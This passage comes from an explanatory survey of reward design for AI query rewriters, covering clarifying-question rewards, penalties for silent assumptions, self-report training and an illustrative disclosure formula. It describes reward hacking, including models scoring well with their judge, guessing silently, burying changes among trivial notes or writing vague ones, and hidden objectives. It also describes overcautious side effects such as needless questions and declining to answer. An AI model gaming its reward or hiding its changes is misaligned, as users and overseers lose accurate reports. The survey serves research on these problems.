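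The paper is unclear about which prompt the reward compares the picture with. Its text describes scoring the picture against the "cleaned prompt", which is the rewrite without its phrase markers, but its formula also includes the original prompt. If the reward uses only the rewrite, it has the loophole in the single-otter example. The higher scores on separate tests make it unlikely that the rewriter exploited this loophole on a large scale.

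### Rewarding questions

A rewriter that can reach the user can also ask for missing details, and training can encourage it to do so. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, which turns ordinary test questions into conversations. In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, but the version the model sees mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. A list records what is missing, and a simulated user reveals an item only when the model asks about it.

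The same kind of list supplies the reward for training.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing items | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

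Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2 to 61.5 percent. The model obtained every missing item before answering 67.9 percent of the time, up from 21.4 percent. GPT-4.1, without this training, got 49.5 percent right but obtained every missing item only 11.8 percent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to correct false statements in a question before answering. The share of answers in which the model corrected every false statement rose from 18.8 to 89.4 percent. A rewriter may need this skill too, because tidying the wording of a false claim can make it look more reliable.

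The training had side effects. The second model asked or checked something unnecessary in 46.3 percent of the false-statement cases. On a separate set of clear tasks, the share the first model handled without asking a question fell from 100 to 62.5 percent. That test may have included only eight clear tasks, since all its published figures are multiples of an eighth. But a drop is plausible because every training conversation began with a faulty question, so the model probably never learned that it could sometimes just answer. WeFair's pass-through examples teach a rewriting model the equivalent lesson, that it can sometimes leave a request unchanged.

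The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded most of the tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning to score well with that judge.

Other rewards are designed to discourage useless questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) scores each question for qualities such as relevance and specificity. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the exchange raises the probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a separate model. That model stays frozen during training, so the agent can't raise its reward by changing the measure. A further bonus goes only to conversations in which the agent asked about an ambiguous query.

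*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate models, not train them, warns that a heavy penalty for irrelevant questions biases models toward making assumptions. Its penalty therefore starts low and grows as the user reveals more.

### Rewarding admissions

Very little of this work penalizes a model for failing to tell the user what it changed. None of the rewards described above for search queries or image prompts includes a term for this. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, but they trained models on math and logic problems with a missing fact, not on rewriting.

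Take the earlier snowball problem, in which Jay makes 20 an hour and needs 60, but leave out how many melt. If *m* snowballs melt each hour, the five kinds of response and their rewards are:

| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "How many melt each hour?" | 1.0 |
| Give a conditional answer | "60 / (20 − *m*) hours" | 0.6 |
| Decline to answer | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 |
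| State an assumption | "Assuming none melt, three hours." | −0.3 |
| Assume silently | "Three hours." | −1.0 |

The last two responses give the same number, so the difference of 0.7 is a direct penalty for silence.

The order makes sense for math, where an answer based on an invented number is usually worthless, but it fits a restaurant search less well. This reward would rank a list that begins "Here are some vegan restaurants" below a refusal to search, even though the list states its assumption.

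Tong and colleagues built 120,000 training problems by removing or blurring a fact needed for the solution, and mixed them with complete problems. They then tested the models on 274 new problems and averaged scores based on the same five categories, where a higher score is better.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Problems with a missing fact | Complete school math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
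| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Reward for correct answers or "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Reward for the five responses | 51.7 | 91.5% |

The second row is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding only results encourages silent guessing. The model got better at complete problems and much worse at noticing incomplete ones. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, with its score for noticing incomplete problems falling from 29.2 to 5.3. A Llama model didn't, but its score had started at only 3.3.

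Training with the new reward scored just three points higher on this model than plain "I don't know" training, and the training and the test use the same definition of good behavior. The average score also doesn't show how often the penalty turned a silent assumption into a stated one. Early in training, the models learned to decline, but they were slower to learn to ask questions or give conditional answers.

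In shorter training runs, raising the share of incomplete problems from 30 to 50 percent improved the missing-fact score from 43.8 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on complete problems from 90.1 to 82.1 percent. A rewriter trained mostly on ambiguous requests might likewise treat clear requests as ambiguous.

Another approach trains a model to report on itself afterward. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), self-report fine-tuning taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. A rewriter might likewise learn to report its additions from fairly simple examples. But adding an unrequested "gym" to a hotel search is neither a factual mistake nor a hidden objective, so this would need to be tested separately.

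*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't make the main model's answers worse. A developer could add a reporter like this to an existing rewriter and have it compare *q*, *c* and *q′* after each rewrite. The rewriter would make just as many changes as before, but the user could find out about them.

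### A reward that counts silence

The formula below is an original illustration with invented weights, not a published or tested method. It combines the result with separate charges for silence and for interrupting the user:

*R* = *S*(*r′*, *q*) − 0.3 × (undisclosed additions) − 0.2 × (questions)

As before, *S*(*r′*, *q*) scores the result against the user's original request. A narrowing counts as an addition.

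| What the rewriter does | Result | Charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows the request silently | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Narrows it and tells the user | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Asks one question first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A reward based only on the result would favor asking and would score the two narrowings equally. With the reward used here, narrowing the request silently is the worst of the three choices. Passing the request through would also score higher than silent narrowing, as long as the result scored above 0.5.

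Disclosing a change shouldn't excuse every mistake, though. Suppose a rewriter is 90 percent sure which of two folders the user wants to delete. If a wrong deletion scores 0, deleting the likelier folder and saying so averages 0.9, while asking first averages 0.8. If a wrong deletion scores −5, as in the earlier example, guessing averages 0.4, so asking scores higher.

A rewriter could also exploit the formula by disclosing trivia. The formula doesn't penalize disclosure, so the rewriter can add whatever it likes and list it all. For example, it might add "vegan" to a restaurant search and mention this in the fourteenth of twenty notes, after obvious assumptions such as that the user wanted places open to the public. The reward would still be 0.8, even if hardly anyone read that far.

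*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with a similar trick in image captions, where a model can hedge so often that the judge finds nothing definite to mark wrong. It allows a number of free hedges and then multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × hedges beyond the free number)

If this were applied to notes, with the first three allowed without a penalty, the reward for the twenty-note answer would fall from 0.8 to 0.15. A fourth note would lower the reward only to 0.72, so a rewriter that made four important changes would still score higher by reporting them all than by leaving one out, which would earn 0.5.

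That holds only if the judge catches at least about one hidden change in four, because the penalty is about 0.08 for the fourth note and 0.3 for a hidden change that the judge catches. The rewriter could also write a note too vague to be useful, such as "adjusted for your preferences". To prevent this, the judge could show the note to another model that hasn't seen the rewrite, and count the change as disclosed only if that model can name it.

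The penalty for asking questions has a similar weakness, because a rewriter can put five questions in one message and be penalized for only one. The judge should therefore count the separate decisions the user has to make.
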